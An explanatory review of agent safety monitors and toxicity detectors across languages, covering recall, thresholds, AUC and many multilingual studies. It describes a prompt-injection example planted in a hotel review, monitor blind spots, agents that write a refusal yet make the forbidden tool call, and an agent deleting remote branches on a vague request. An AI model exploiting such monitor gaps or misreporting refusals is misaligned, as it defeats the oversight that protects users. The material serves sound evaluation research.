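# How well agent safety monitors work across languages, dialects and paraphrase

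## What agent safety monitors do and how their reliability is measured

An agent safety monitor is a program that reads an AI agent's instructions, reasoning or actions and flags or blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions it uses to search the web, send an email, run a command or change a file. Companies add monitors partly because human supervision becomes less careful over time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each command by default, and users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), hands most of those approvals to a monitor.

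A monitor's verdict should depend on what a request or action means, regardless of its language or phrasing. This is far from guaranteed. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) points out that users write in many languages, while the agent monitors researchers have released come with English prompts and are trained on English benchmarks. If the Swahili translation of an English request gets a different verdict, Swahili speakers either lose protection or have their ordinary work blocked.

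### Where a monitor sits

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the highest-rated hotel in Paris and email the address to the user's sister. The agent calls a search tool, reads listings and guest reviews, compares the ratings and calls an email tool. In one review, an attacker has planted an instruction to forward the user's last ten emails to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

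A monitor on the user's request would flag nothing here, because the request is harmless. A monitor on outside text would read the reviews before the agent does and could catch the planted sentence. A step-level guard, which judges each tool call before the agent carries it out, could stop an email addressed to a stranger. A trajectory monitor reads the record of the whole run: the request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It has the most evidence, but that evidence may arrive after the emails have been sent. *ToolSafe* (2026) criticizes the usual reliance on complete plans or trajectories for this reason, and *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to judge both individual steps and whole trajectories.

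Claude Code's auto mode has monitors in two of these positions. One scans the results of tool calls and adds a warning when they look like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other judges proposed actions, using only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. As a result, the verdict depends heavily on the user's wording. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it deleted branches on the remote server. Auto mode would block that because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The monitor has to judge how much permission "clean up" gives, and a translation can lose that nuance. Anthropic gives no results by language.

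The rule-based monitors in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can allow a call, block it, or send the agent corrective feedback. They alert a human once the agent has used up its retries.

A monitor's position also limits what it can check, whatever the language. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which ones each kind of control can check. A gateway in front of the agent's tool servers cannot observe a background process that the agent starts and leaves running. Five of the 15 routes can be checked only by a control in the core of the operating system. A language test that feeds cases straight to a monitor measures how well it judges those cases, but in real use some of them may never reach it.

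### Verdicts, refusals and harm

Much of the evidence on safety across languages counts how often agents refuse requests, which doesn't measure how well monitors work. Refusals come from the agent's own training, while a monitor is a separate check that may catch or miss unsafe actions the agent attempts. Neither refusals nor monitor verdicts establish whether any harm followed.

Models that refuse a harmful request in text sometimes still make the unsafe tool call. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of harmful requests, as plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary tool prompts, depending on the model. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 and found that an agent would sometimes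 write a refusal and make the forbidden call in the same run. This happened 219 times even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised. When the researchers switched on software rules that blocked forbidden calls, less private data leaked, but the models attempted those calls no less often.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, scores harm and refusal separately. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a judge model grades from 0 to 1 how far the agent got with the harmful task, and another judge looks for a refusal anywhere in the run, including after several tool calls. A run counted as a refusal may therefore contain some harm. In a translated test, a low harm score can mean that the agent misunderstood the task and failed at it, so the score alone doesn't show that safety measures worked.

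### How monitors reach a verdict

A lexical monitor matches words or patterns from a list. Its behaviour across languages depends on what the list covers and what text the monitor reads. A rule against `rm -rf /`, a command that erases a computer's files, works equally well when the user writes in Amharic, because the command stays the same. But a rule that matches prose does not carry over to other languages. For example, one of the rules Gupta and colleagues used to score tool calls matches terms such as "evade" and "bypass" in a call's arguments, so it would miss the same argument written in Turkish.

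Learned monitors use a trained model to make their decisions. The smallest are text classifiers. Developers train a classifier on many examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting its weights until it gives the harmful ones higher scores. The trained classifier then gives any new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a toxicity classifier of this kind whose documentation lists fourteen training languages. Dutch, Polish and Portuguese are not among them, so in those languages the classifier depends on whatever carries over from the languages it was trained on.

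A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label requests, answers or actions as safe or unsafe. Its score is often the probability it assigns to the "unsafe" label. Llama Guard, a well-known family of guard models from Meta, consists of small language models further trained on lists of hazard categories. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that these models' reliance on text is a drawback for monitoring agents, because Llama Guard's verdict on a file-erasing command depends on the surrounding words, even though the command is irreversible whatever those words are.

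Developers can also skip the special training and prompt a general model to act as judge. Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave most of the guards in their study the same prompt, with separate fields for a malicious user request, an attack from a third party and a harmful action, and combined the answers into one score. Auto mode's action monitor is also a prompted general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A list of permitted tools lets actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the model. For every other action, the model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

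### What counts as the same meaning

The same instruction can reach a monitor in many forms:

| Variation | What changes | "Delete the old files" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | the wording, within one language | "Please get rid of the old files" |
| Translation | the language | "Lösche die alten Dateien" (German) |
| Dialect | grammar and vocabulary, to those of a region or community | "Get shot of them old files" (northern England) |
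| Code-switching | two or more languages in one text | "Borra los old files" (Spanish and English) |
| Romanised text | the script, to Latin letters | "Purani filein hata do" (Hindi) |

Languages also differ in resource level, meaning how much text exists for training models. Studies define these levels differently, so a label such as "low-resource" is only roughly comparable between them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1%, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, are low-resource. Demirkiran and Ernstberger use an academic classification of languages by available data.

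A changed verdict counts as a monitor error only if the meaning stayed the same, which is hard to ensure with instructions to agents. "Delete the old files" and "delete all the old files, I've checked with the team" differ in scope and permission, so a good monitor should treat them differently. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore required their translations to keep file names, web addresses, dates and amounts unchanged, and to add no hint of urgency, permission or wider scope. Two models from different developers then checked that each version asked for the same task. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (2026) adds that researchers must decide which texts are equivalent before they look at the model's output. Otherwise they can explain away an inconvenient change of verdict by deciding afterwards that the meaning had shifted.

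Even careful studies include paraphrase pairs that may not mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which studies rewordings of a chat model's answers, opens with two refusals. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The second refusal also says that the conversation is unsafe, so the two may not be equivalent. But both are harmless, so the low score is wrong either way. A study depends less on exact equivalence when the right answer is known independently.

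The reverse problem is the contrast case, a harmless text that looks harmful because it shares words or form with a harmful one. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an unknown adult writing to a 13-year-old or from the child's older sibling planning a surprise present. Contrast cases show whether a monitor that catches harm responds to meaning or only to vocabulary.

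### The basic measures

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that a monitor flags. If it flags eight of ten unsafe cases, recall is 80% and the other two are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. If it flags ten of 200 safe cases, the rate is 5%. Either number means little alone, since a monitor that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false-positive rate.

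Anthropic reports that the full auto mode system missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed only about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A sample of 52 is too small to measure miss rates separately for several languages.

Most learned monitors produce a score and flag a case when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Auto mode's two passes show the same trade-off. The quick pass alone misses 6.6% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of the harmless ones. After the slower pass reviews the flags, 17% of the dangerous actions are missed and 0.4% of the harmless ones are wrongly flagged. With guard models that give only labels, users face a similar choice about which labels to count as flags. Qwen3Guard,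 a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a "Controversial" label as well as an "Unsafe" one. When Sabadin and colleagues counted both as flags, the smallest version flagged 78% to 85% of harmless contrast cases in ten of their eleven languages. Counting only "Unsafe" lowered this to between 40% and 50%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", allows comparisons that don't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, according to *Classification*, a page of Google's machine-learning course. For example, if two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.3 and two safe ones score 0.4 and 0.2, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four unsafe–safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means every unsafe case scores above every safe one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

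The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when someone translates or rewords the cases. It needs no labels, but it is the easiest of these measures to misread. Some monitors change their verdicts even when the wording stays the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the spacing in requests, as a placebo, and the open model gpt-oss-120b still changed 12.7% of its verdicts. They subtract each monitor's placebo rate from its flip rate under translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found, over ten runs of each prompt, that chat models' answers to safety prompts are also less stable in low-resource languages, so a single run can make the language effect look larger than it is.

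The flip rate also depends on how flips are counted. Pinneri and Louizos count an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so ten paraphrases with an independent 5% chance each of flipping would give a rate of about 40%. A flip is also not necessarily a mistake. One agent guard in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study changed 8% of its verdicts on German requests, and its false-positive rate fell by 7.6 percentage points.

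### One threshold, two kinds of failure

An invented example shows why researchers need both AUC and results at a fixed threshold. A monitor scores two harmful and two harmless requests in English, then their exact translations into languages B and C. It flags any request that scores above 0.5.

| | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Harmful request 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
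| Harmless request 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Harmless request 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Recall at 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False-positive rate at 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The monitor gives the same verdicts in languages B and C, missing both harmful requests in each. In B, it still scores the harmful requests above the harmless ones, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both harmful requests without a false alarm. In C, any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests would also flag both harmless ones. A study that records only verdicts would not show that B needs a lower threshold while C needs a better monitor.

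English needs a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 and B needs one between 0.2 and 0.35, so no single threshold works for both, and each language would need its own. Pooling the results hides this problem. The AUC across both languages is 15 out of 16, or 0.94, which looks excellent even though the monitor misses every harmful request in one of them.

Real systems show both faults. Aziz and colleagues found a pattern close to language B in three small open models from 2024, using a harmfulness score computed from each model's internal activity. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts scored lower but mostly remained separable from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. Because the score relates to the models' own refusals rather than to a separate monitor, the result is only a parallel.

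The classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested is closer to language C, but it is also badly calibrated. Its typical score for a harmless contrast case was 0.03 in French, well below a threshold of 0.5, and 0.83 in Portuguese, well above it. Its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, and changing the threshold could not fix such poor ranking.

More recent models do much better, but their confidence scores are still less reliable in Tamil than in English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading open models that return a probability for each possible answer, on 17 kinds of task, including content safety. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil. The scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.853 in Tamil compared with 0.895 in English. A stricter threshold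 for Tamil could bring accuracy back to 95%, but only 60% of cases would then get a confident enough answer, compared with 85% in English.

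## Toxicity detectors and word lists in many languages

Researchers have tested detectors of toxic text (hateful, abusive or obscene language) across languages for far longer than they have tested agent monitors. Most of these detectors are word lists, trained classifiers or guard models, the same designs that agent monitors use. But the tests use social media posts and short invented statements rather than instructions to agents.

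### Training in one language and testing in another

The oldest method is to train a classifier on labelled posts in one language, usually English, and run it on posts in another. This can work because developers build the classifier on a model already trained on text in many languages. That model splits words into fragments and uses the same set of fragments for every language, so part of what it learns from English posts applies to other languages. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), such models improved markedly on word lists but still perform unevenly across scripts, dialects and languages with little training text.

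Early tests of classifiers trained in one language and used in another were discouraging. Debora Nozza tested them in 2021 on posts about women and immigrants in English, Spanish and Italian, and *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) used the same design. The classifiers often failed on taboo and colloquial expressions specific to one language. In *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that classifiers trained directly on the target language consistently did best.

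Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) ran a much larger test, published in October 2026 as *When Does Hate Transfer?*. They trained one classifier in each of 14 languages and tested each on all 14. Every classifier started from Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, and in most languages it was trained on about 9,000 posts, half of them hateful. They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. On a test set split evenly between hateful and harmless posts, random guessing scores about 50, and giving every post the same label scores about 33.

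The English classifier scored 96 on English posts, 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. Classifiers trained in French, Spanish and German scored 94, 90 and 90 on their own languages. The gap was much smaller for some other pairs. The Urdu classifier scored 85 on Hindi, the same as the Hindi one, and the Indonesian classifier scored 79 on Persian, where the Persian one scored 80. But the Chinese classifier scored 42 on Spanish and 38 on Arabic, worse than guessing. Of the three factors measured, structural similarity between the two languages predicted the scores best, but the correlation was only 0.46.

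Pooling the training data from all 14 languages helped the languages that already scored well. Scores rose by 2 points in English and French and by 5 in Spanish, but fell by 16 in both Persian and Malay. Pooling data only from languages that had transferred well to each other lowered no scores, and the largest gain was 6 points.

Bokaei and colleagues read individual posts and found that detection transferred best between languages when the abuse was open. A Persian classifier recognised a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult. A Spanish classifier recognised crude insults against feminists in Chinese but did poorly on a post that blamed an emperor's ruin on his consort's family, a historical reference meant to disparage women. A Korean classifier did much better on posts of that kind. These findings come from selected examples because only some of the datasets label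 implicit hate separately.

One weakness of the design is that changing the language usually means changing the dataset too. Ten of the 14 languages come from separate datasets, which differ in platforms, years and labelling rules. For example, the Arabic posts date from 2016 to 2018 and the Persian posts from 2020 to 2022. The English and German posts come from the same source and cover the same years, but they still differ in their mix of platforms and in their labels. A classifier tested in its own language has the advantage of topics and labelling habits that match its training data, so part of the 21-point gap in German may come from the data rather than the language.

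Results for newer detectors suggest that training in a few languages can carry over fairly well, on average, to others. OmniTOX, which *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents as a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages, had a mean AUC of 0.82 across 30 test languages after training on English and Spanish alone. *Seamless* (2023) reported that training an earlier detector of toxic speech and text on only those two languages lowered its AUC by 4% across 19 others. Even with a mean AUC of 0.82, OmniTOX could be close to guessing in a few of the 30 languages.

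### Test suites written by native speakers

A functional suite avoids some of these problems by testing one ability at a time. It consists of short statements with a clear right answer, grouped by what they test, such as threats, slurs or negated hate. *HateCheck* (2020) introduced such a suite for English hate speech, with 3,728 cases in 29 groups. Almost a third of the cases are harmless, and many of those are contrast cases. One group consists of neutral statements that mention a minority, such as "I live with two" followed by the minority's name. The four models tested got between 20.6% and 100% of these right.

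Multilingual HateCheck extended the suite to ten more languages, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers with experience in hate speech research started from the English cases but adapted the idioms, slurs and swear words, and three other native speakers checked every case. Such care is unusual in the field. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies and found that many rely entirely on machine translation of existing benchmarks. Only 7.7% of the datasets included any language with virtually no digital text.

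Röttger and colleagues used their suite to test a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its macro-F1 was 84.7 on ordinary Spanish posts outside its training data and 69.5 on the Spanish suite. The table gives its accuracy in percent on four of the groups, in one training language and four others.

| Group of cases | Italian (trained) | German | Polish | Arabic | Hindi (romanised) |
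|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: compares people to animals or objects | 95.0 | 94.3 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| Harmless: praises a protected group | 81.4 | 59.0 | 73.8 | 47.6 | 40.0 |
| Harmless: negates a hateful statement | 33.6 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 17.9 | 10.0 |
| Harmless: quotes hate to condemn it | 37.9 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 10.3 | 17.1 |

The classifier recognised most open hate in all ten languages, and its F1 on hateful cases varied by less than 8 points. The main problem was its performance on harmless cases, which a test of recall alone would not have measured. F1 on those cases ranged from 37.7 in Hindi to 61.1 in Mandarin. In Arabic and Hindi the classifier labelled most cases hateful, including more than half of the statements praising a minority. In Spanish it tended to miss hate instead, recognising only 43.3% of hateful statements containing slurs, even though it had been trained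 on Spanish.

Four years later, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated most of the English templates for its test suites, and native speakers edited the results. The best of the twelve models tested, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, reached an F1 of 89 in Indonesian, 88 in Vietnamese, 83 in Tagalog and 80 in Thai. Quoted hate and negated hate again caused the most trouble, probably because a statement condemning hate often repeats its words, and a model can mistake the statement for hate.

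Models differ in which language they handle worst. Seven of the nine smaller open models that Ng and colleagues tested did worst in Tagalog, while o3 and Google's Gemini did worst in Thai. Pangea, an open model whose multilingual training data included no Tagalog, scored 54 in that language, then 68 after further training that included Tagalog posts. A ranking of languages by difficulty therefore reflects the training data of particular models as much as the languages themselves.

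The best evidence for African languages comes from *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), in which native speakers labelled tweets in 15 languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The study's best classifier, trained on all 15 languages together, had an average macro-F1 of 78, with 63 in Algerian Arabic and 91 in Swahili. GPT-4o, a leading general model in 2024, averaged about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 when the prompt included 20 labelled examples.

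The classifier trained only on Yoruba recognised abusive and neutral tweets well, but its F1 for hateful ones was 7, a serious failure that the averages don't show. It had fewer than 200 hateful tweets to learn from. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 53 on the same class. A classifier can look adequate on average in a language while missing nearly all of the rarest and most serious category. The cases agent monitors need to catch are similarly rare, because most of what agents do is harmless.

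### What a word list covers

Word lists are the easiest detectors to extend to new languages, because they need translators rather than thousands of labelled posts. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a translation project at Meta, produced lists of toxic terms for 200 languages. The shortest had 36 entries, the longest 6,078 and the median 143. The lengths vary partly because of grammar. Czech and Polish words take many endings, and each form needs its own entry, so their lists have 2,534 and 2,004 entries.

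Other collections are just as uneven. The merged lists in *The Constant in HATE* (2024) contain 7,041 words in Dutch, 4,316 in English and 1,831 in Arabic. A collection described in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) has only 133 entries for Hindi.

How well word-list matching works also depends on the language. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used the Meta lists to look for toxic words that a translation system had added when translating harmless English sentences. Their software matched an entry only when spaces or punctuation surrounded it, so that a short swear word would not match part of a longer word such as "assistant". They had to drop 27 languages, including Thai, Hindi and Bengali, because the software could not separate the words properly. They dropped Igbo and Pangasinan because too many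 listed words were toxic only in some contexts.

Native speakers then checked the flagged translations in eight languages or scripts. In Spanish, all 1,827 flags were correct. In Western Persian, 427 of 1,192 were wrong (35.8%), and in Simplified Chinese, 29 of 49 were wrong (59.2%). These percentages are shares of the flags, not false-positive rates. Precision varied widely between languages even though the method was the same and the word lists were mostly translated from one English original.

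The checkers found misses in at most 2.9% of the unflagged sentences they read. But Costa-jussà and colleagues told them to count only variants of words already on the list, such as a missing plural, so the figure excludes toxic sentences built from unlisted words.

Word lists also make errors within a single language, because a word's meaning depends on context. The Nigerian word *aboki* means "friend" in the north of the country and can be an insult in the south. When Muhammad and colleagues used hateful and abusive keywords to find Hausa posts on Twitter, most of the results were neutral. In English, *MuTox* (2024) found that mild words such as "stupid" and "fool" caused many false alarms, while slurs were usually flagged correctly but accounted for little of the toxic speech. Adding common words to a list raises recall but causes more false alarms, and adding rare ones barely raises recall.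 For speech, *Seamless* reported that a trained detector had almost 30% higher recall than a word list applied to transcripts, at the same precision.

### Five systems in eleven languages

The most informative comparison of the three designs is the 2026 test by Sabadin and colleagues, which ran a word list, a classifier and three guard models on the same cases, selected from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck. For each language, the test used 882 to 973 harmless contrast cases and 138 to 145 cases of implicit hate. The contrast cases were neutral mentions of minorities, negated hate, statements that quote hate to condemn it, and harmless swearing. The implicit hate cases disparaged a group without slurs, swear words or open insults.

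The word list was HurtLex, which its makers built largely by translating an Italian source into more than fifty languages. The researchers removed very common words such as "people" from the list, then flagged any case that contained a remaining word. The classifier was the openly available toxicity model described earlier, with a threshold of 0.5. Two of the guard models were the 0.6-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, which its developers say covers 119 languages. The third was PolyGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 17 languages, including all eleven in the test. To save time, the researchers ran the guard models on a sample of at least 418 harmless cases in most languages.

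Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless contrast cases flagged, followed by the percentage of implicit hate missed. Lower is better for both.

| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
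| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
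| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The word list flagged 52.7% of harmless cases in English and 4.3% in Arabic, where it missed all of the implicit hate. Across the eleven languages, false alarms and misses had a rank correlation of −0.91, so languages with more false alarms tended to have fewer misses.

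The words HurtLex contains in each language explain this pattern. Implicit hate contains no slurs, so most of the cases the list caught matched on words for a group of people, such as "gay" or "black". Harmless statements about those groups use the same words, so the list flags both kinds of statement in languages where it has many such words and neither kind where it has few. It could match nothing in romanised Hindi, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, and the test cases use Latin letters.

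A longer list doesn't solve the problem. When Sabadin and colleagues put the common words back, misses in English fell from 60.7% to 45.7%, but false alarms rose from 52.7% to 70.2%. In every language, the list's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones) was between 0.43 and 0.53, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The classifier doesn't use a word list, but a fixed threshold produced a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed hate, with a correlation of −0.73. Its scores ran high in Portuguese and low in French. At the same threshold of 0.5, it therefore flagged 57.8% of harmless cases and missed 24.6% of the hate in Portuguese, but flagged 41.9% and missed 54.3% in French. Raising the threshold to 0.7 strengthened the correlation to −0.88. A single threshold therefore gives speakers of some languages more false alarms and speakers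 of others less protection.

The guard models did not show this trade-off, and the two larger ones were much better at telling hate from harmless text. The next table gives the AUC of every system except the word list, which does not produce scores. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, who labelled the same cases when the suites were made.

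| Language | Native speakers | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
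| French | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In nine of the languages, mean AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best and worst language therefore grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.33 for PolyGuard. Arabic and Hindi are both among the 17 languages PolyGuard was trained on, so training on a language was not enough to ensure good detection. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the cases themselves do not explain the models' low scores.

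In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless cases, more than in any other language, and also missed 15.9% of implicit hate, almost three times its worst rate in the nine better-served languages. Its AUC was 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so changing the threshold would not fix both problems.

A single error rate can be misleading for romanised Hindi. All three guard models raised fewer false alarms there than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate, so the low false-alarm rates don't show that the models treat Hindi speakers well. The classifier missed only 18.6% of the hate, which Sabadin and colleagues take as a sign that it can handle romanised Hindi. That seems generous, since it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless cases. Its AUC of 0.64 was the best of the five systems, but still far below that of the native speakers.

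Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the human standard is unusually low because the annotators labelled 55% of the harmless contrast cases as hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch. The English standard of 0.99 is probably too high, because HateCheck kept only cases on which most annotators agreed. Without English, the systems still fell short in 46 of 50 combinations.

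These numbers are not a reliable estimate of guard models' error rates in normal use. Developers built the three guards to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, but here they received isolated statements about minorities as if a user had typed them to a chatbot. A guard that flags a request quoting a hateful remark may be following its policy, so the high false-alarm rates are especially doubtful. The unfamiliar task is less likely to explain the collapse in Arabic and romanised Hindi, because it was the same in all eleven languages.

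The cases are also not translations of each other, so some of the variation between languages may come from how the cases were written. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, and results for low-resource languages could well be worse.

### Does behaviour carry across languages better than vocabulary?

Sabadin and colleagues conclude from the evidence on hate speech that false alarms and misses both occur because systems classify messages by how they look instead of what they do. They cite HateCheck's results on harmless uses of offensive words. The four models tested classified almost all the harmless swearing correctly, but only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. The models' training data presumably included plenty of harmless swearing and little friendly use of slurs.

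They propose defining harm by behaviour. Many serious harms are acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret, demanding a payment or cutting someone off from friends. A study of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children found that much of the manipulation consisted of praise, small talk and questions about the child's life, which no list of harmful words would match. People can perform the same acts in any language, so a monitor that recognised the acts rather than the words would, at least in principle, have the same target in every language.

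The researchers draw two predictions from this. A system that recognises behaviour should separate harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in every language it serves, and its performance should vary less between languages than that of a system that relies on words. They showed that five existing systems fall short of native speakers, but they tested neither prediction on a system designed to recognise behaviour. To test the idea, they would need matched harmful and harmless messages about grooming, coercion or scams in several languages, and they know of no public dataset that has them.

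Sabadin, Harding and Kingston have an interest in the answer through Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston advises it. Their interest matters more for the proposal than for the measurements, because they tested no Tuteliq product and released their code and the individual verdicts so that others can check the measurements.

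The main objection, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a system must understand a language before it can recognise behaviour in it. A better definition of harm won't help a guard model that can't tell Arabic insinuation from Arabic counter-speech. Bokaei and colleagues also found that their classifiers' ability to detect openly abusive wording transferred between distant languages, while their ability to detect hate without marked words often did not. A simple version of the argument would predict the opposite.

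The two findings can both be right. Implicit hate often relies on local history, and training a classifier on slurs does little to teach it anything else. A demand for money relies less on local knowledge, which may make it easier to recognise across languages. This is plausible but has not yet been tested directly. Monitoring for such acts would also reduce privacy, because recognising an act like isolation means reading whole conversations.

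### The record of deployed moderation

The clearest evidence of unequal protection outside the laboratory concerns Meta. Sabadin and colleagues recount that the consultancy BSR, in a human rights assessment requested by Facebook, concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite a 2023 Amnesty International report, which found that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. These cases involve staffing and company decisions as well as detectors, so they cannot show how much classifiers contributed to the failures.

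BSR's later assessment of Meta, published in 2022, covers the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021 and comes closer to isolating the role of detectors. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content and left up more violating Hebrew content, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Similarly, the word list in the eleven-language test produced more false alarms where it had coverage and more misses where it had none.

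African users have also encountered both errors. Muhammad and colleagues describe documented cases in the Global South where there was no moderation, and others where platforms censored harmless posts because they relied on keywords without context. They advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers of the language to decide.

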